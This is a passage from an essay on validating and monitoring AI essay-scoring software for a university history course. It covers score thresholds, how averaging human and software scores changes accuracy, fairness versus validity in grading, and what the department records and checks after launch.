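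shift in the final grade = error in the software's score × software's share of the essay score × essay's share of the grade

The software gives Ben three points more than the historians do. If it marks alone and the essay is the whole grade, he gains all 3 points. If a historian's separate score counts for half and the essay is 40% of the grade, he gains 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points. If the software only picks out essays for a second reading, he gains nothing directly. Even 0.6 points can decide a seminar place, so the department still needs evidence when the software's share of the grade is smaller, though it needs less.

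Williamson, Xi and Breyer also proposed thresholds for software that checks or joins a human marker. The software's QWK with human scores should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two people, and its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. They suggest stricter limits for software that marks alone. The OpRaise models fall below 0.70 at all three universities. GPT-5.5 reaches 0.75 on GCSE English, but the two examiners would miss the threshold themselves, since their QWK with each other was 0.65. Because agreement alone is weak evidence of validity, the department should treat these limits as a minimum.

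### Three uses of the same software

Suppose first that students use the software only to practice on drafts, and nothing it returns counts. Poor measurement is the worse failure here. Students lose nothing by getting different comments, because they probably need different advice. But a consistent error in the comments teaches the whole class the same mistake, and this software would teach Ana to pad her essays. The department should check that the comments are accurate and that the historians think students who follow them write better essays. It needs little evidence about exact scores, which it could hide.

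In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at a London business school, uses the marking workload to explain why AI appeals to staff. Reading fifty 1,500-word essays and writing 200 words on each comes to 85,000 words for one assignment. But Copeland also points out that feedback is one of the main ways students get their instructor's expertise applied to their own work. Students lose this when software replaces the instructor's comments, but not when it comments on extra drafts that nobody would otherwise have read.

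For a course grade, poor measurement is again the worse failure, because the grade certifies what a student learned and determines who joins the seminar. Unequal treatment within one class is easier to find and repair, because the same few historians can compare notes, reread a batch, and correct a harsh marker. These checks don't expose an error that affects similar essays alike. In England, the Office for Students also requires assessments to measure students' knowledge and skills reliably, and can impose sanctions if they don't, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026).

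ai@cam, the Cambridge programme behind OpRaise, concluded that the AI systems it tested were not accurate or valid enough for formal assessment. It also warned that results from one university can't show that another is ready, and advised testing on local assignments, students and marking practices. Newer models may do better, which is a good reason to test again. The invented software has had its local test and failed, so it should not score the Athens essays for credit. Once someone has removed its preference for length, it might earn a place as a check on the historians.

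Unequal treatment does more damage in a national qualification, because employers and universities read the grade without knowing the school, the marker or the student. It already happens under human marking. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported research suggesting that many thousands of those pupils could have passed if senior examiners had decided their grades. Since human markers tire and their standards drift, the e-Assessment Association reasonably concludes that AI should be judged on whether it makes the whole process more accurate and consistent, not on whether it is perfect.

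That is a good argument for using software somewhere in the process, but a weaker one for letting it mark alone, because a single scorer would repeat the same errors on every script in the country. Joanna Williamson finds no general case for AI marking of high-stakes qualifications and wants evidence specific to each one. That evidence is expensive to collect in England because examination boards rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand. English-language tests can spread the cost because they set similar tasks for similar candidates year after year. Ofqual therefore takes a precautionary approach in a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year. Its policy allows software as a second marker, a use the GCSE results support.

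### Averaging a historian and the software

Software that joins a human marker can add a good deal, provided that the two make different mistakes. In the earlier invented example, one historian's scores correlated at 0.64 with understanding and the software's at 0.69. Suppose both sets of scores have the same spread and the department averages them. Then

correlation of the average with understanding = (0.64 + 0.69) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

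where r is the correlation between the historian's scores and the software's. If they have nothing in common except that both partly follow understanding, r is 0.64 × 0.69 = 0.44, and the average reaches 1.33 ÷ 1.70 = 0.78. That is better than two historians (0.73), for half the historians' time.

| How the two scores are related | r | Average's correlation with understanding |
|---|---|---|
| They share nothing but understanding | 0.44 | 0.78 |
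| Their fixed errors overlap as much as these numbers allow | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| The historian copies the software | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The historian and the software share fixed errors if, for example, both overrate fluent prose. This overlap removes more than half of the gain over the software alone. Some gain remains because half the variation in a single historian's scores is random, and the software doesn't share that randomness. But a historian who copies the software's score adds nothing, and anchoring makes some copying likely.

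The calculation also gives the department a way to detect whether historians are copying the software's scores. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.98, two independent sets of scores can't be expected to correlate above √(0.5 × 0.98) = 0.70. If the historians' scores correlate at 0.9 with the software's, the historians almost certainly aren't marking independently. This check is useful because rules requiring human review seldom include a way to test whether it happened. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, for instance, requires the English awarding body's assessors to review and critically evaluate what AI tools produce, but a signature alone can't show that they did.

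The assumption of equal spread matters less. If the software's scores had half the spread of the historian's, a plain average would give the historian's scores more weight and reach 0.76.

There is reason to expect human raters and scoring software to make different mistakes. ETS says human raters can judge the quality of an argument and whether its claims are true, which feature-based software does badly if at all. Joanna Williamson describes a study in which Casabianca and colleagues found the evidence for GPT-4's scores too weak to justify reporting them unless a human rating or e-rater's score also counted.

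But a better correlation for 200 students doesn't mean a better grade for each of them. Ana's 11 from the historians and 9 from the software average to 10, while Ben's 10 and 13 average to 11.5. The average is more accurate across the class than either score alone, but it wrongly ranks Ben above Ana. Averaging reduces errors that nobody has identified, but once the department knows that length is inflating Ben's score, it should fix that first.

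### When the conflict remains

Some conflict between procedural fairness and construct validity will remain however the system is repaired. Even if essay length no longer affects grades, the department must choose between criteria that every marker applies in the same way and judgements on which two good historians sometimes differ. It must also decide whether Ana's seminar teacher may take into account what Ana said in class. People who have thought hard about assessment disagree about whether fairness or validity should come first.

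Public examining systems put comparability first. Ofqual's *Stakeholder Newsletter* (2026) explains that boards set grade boundaries each year when marking is nearly complete, higher for an easier paper and lower for a harder one, so that each grade demands a comparable standard. The best argument for this priority is that people who will never meet the student rely on the grade, and they can't adjust for a lenient marker or a teacher who argued well on the student's behalf. Evidence that only some students can supply also tends to favour those with confident schools and parents. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, has accordingly promised "far, far more scrutiny" of proposals for written coursework in new qualifications, according to FE Week's *More scrutiny of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*.

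Grade boundaries set after marking can also compensate for a software error that is the same for everyone, because the boundaries move with the scores, but they can't correct a bonus that Ben gets and Ana doesn't.

Scholars who follow Moss or Sadler give priority to rich evidence. Their best argument is that a grade is a claim about a particular person, and that a department can always make its scores more uniform by asking for less. On this view, historians who disagree about a grade should read more of the student's work and discuss it further. *Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment* describes a university that has worked partly in this way. The New Jersey Institute of Technology used a standardised test for placement, writing samples with a 48-hour limit to find students who needed help, and teachers' judgement of a term's writing for course grades. The grade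 was therefore based on the richest evidence about each student. The weakness of this approach is that students must trust the judges, who may disagree as widely as the pairs of teachers in Connecticut did.

The remaining position is that there is no choice to make. Williamson, Xi and Breyer treat fairness as comparable validity for the relevant groups of test takers, so a score that measures Ben's understanding and Ana's word count is unfair even if the software applied its rules evenly. The best argument for this view is that the value of equal treatment depends on the purpose of the rule. It is no consolation to the barber who failed an algebra test that every other applicant took it too. This seems right, and it means the 9 and the 13 can't be defended on the grounds that the same software graded everyone. The argument helps less when both options are partly valid, as they usually are,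 since no score measures understanding perfectly.

The intended use settles most of the remaining questions for the Athens department. It is choosing students for its own seminar and can collect more evidence about them, so it has little reason to accept a narrow measure just to make them comparable with students elsewhere. It can keep much of the comparability by asking every student for the same kinds of extra evidence, such as a short conversation about their sources, and by leaving out the teacher's private recollection of Ana. An examination board with half a million candidates can't collect this extra evidence, so it could reasonably accept a narrower task that it can mark to one standard.

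### What to record after launch

A decision to use the software applies to one version of it, one task and one group of students. For each essay, the department should therefore record the model's name and version, the prompt, the settings, the software's score, any score a historian gave before seeing the software's, and the final grade with the reason for any change.

Records help only if somebody reads them. *Pearson fined over 14-year failure to spot marking check issue* (Kenney, 2026) describes a case that did not involve AI marking. In 2011 the examination board Pearson made a temporary change to an automated check on its moderators, who verify coursework marks, and never reversed it. Pearson found the change only after a complaint in 2025 and could not determine whether it had affected any students. The Athens department should give every temporary change an end date and name the person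 who will undo it. It should also use the same model and prompt for a whole class, and rescore its fixed set of essays before adopting a new version.

The distribution of scores is the easiest thing to monitor. With 200 students a year and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of 0.2, so a shift of half a point needs an explanation. The cause might be a better class or a more lenient model. An unchanged distribution is only weak evidence that the grading is sound, since the scores may still go to the wrong students.

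Bias between groups takes longer to detect. With 50 second-language writers and 150 others each year, a real bias of 0.4 points could be mistaken for chance after one year. Over three years the standard error of the gap falls to 0.14, and the same bias would be clear. This calculation assumes that historians also score every essay. If they score only a sample, the department should include extra essays by second-language writers.

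Successful appeals are most useful for what they have in common. Suppose 12 appeals succeed in a year and nine concern essays under 650 words, although only a quarter of the class's essays were that short. The department would have expected about three, so it should check for the length error again.

Continued human scoring is the check on all the other checks. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) covers monitoring both human raters and software, and the department needs both because its historians' scoring can drift too. If historians score 40 randomly chosen essays without seeing the software's scores, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.3. That is small enough to detect a one-point shift, and the scoring takes about ten hours. Two historians should score some of the same essays, and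 each year they should repeat a few of the alterations to length and reasoning, because students adapt to whatever earns points.

The department should agree beforehand on what will make it stop using the software, for example an average difference of more than one point, and on who has the authority to send all 200 essays back to the historians. Those historians must still be able to mark them. Joanna Williamson warns that replacing human markers could drain expertise from the system, so marking the yearly sample also keeps the staff in practice. The sample lets the standard change as well. If the course adds a unit on slavery in Athens, historians will start to expect essays to cover it, and the department can use their scores to see where the software is still applying last year's standard.
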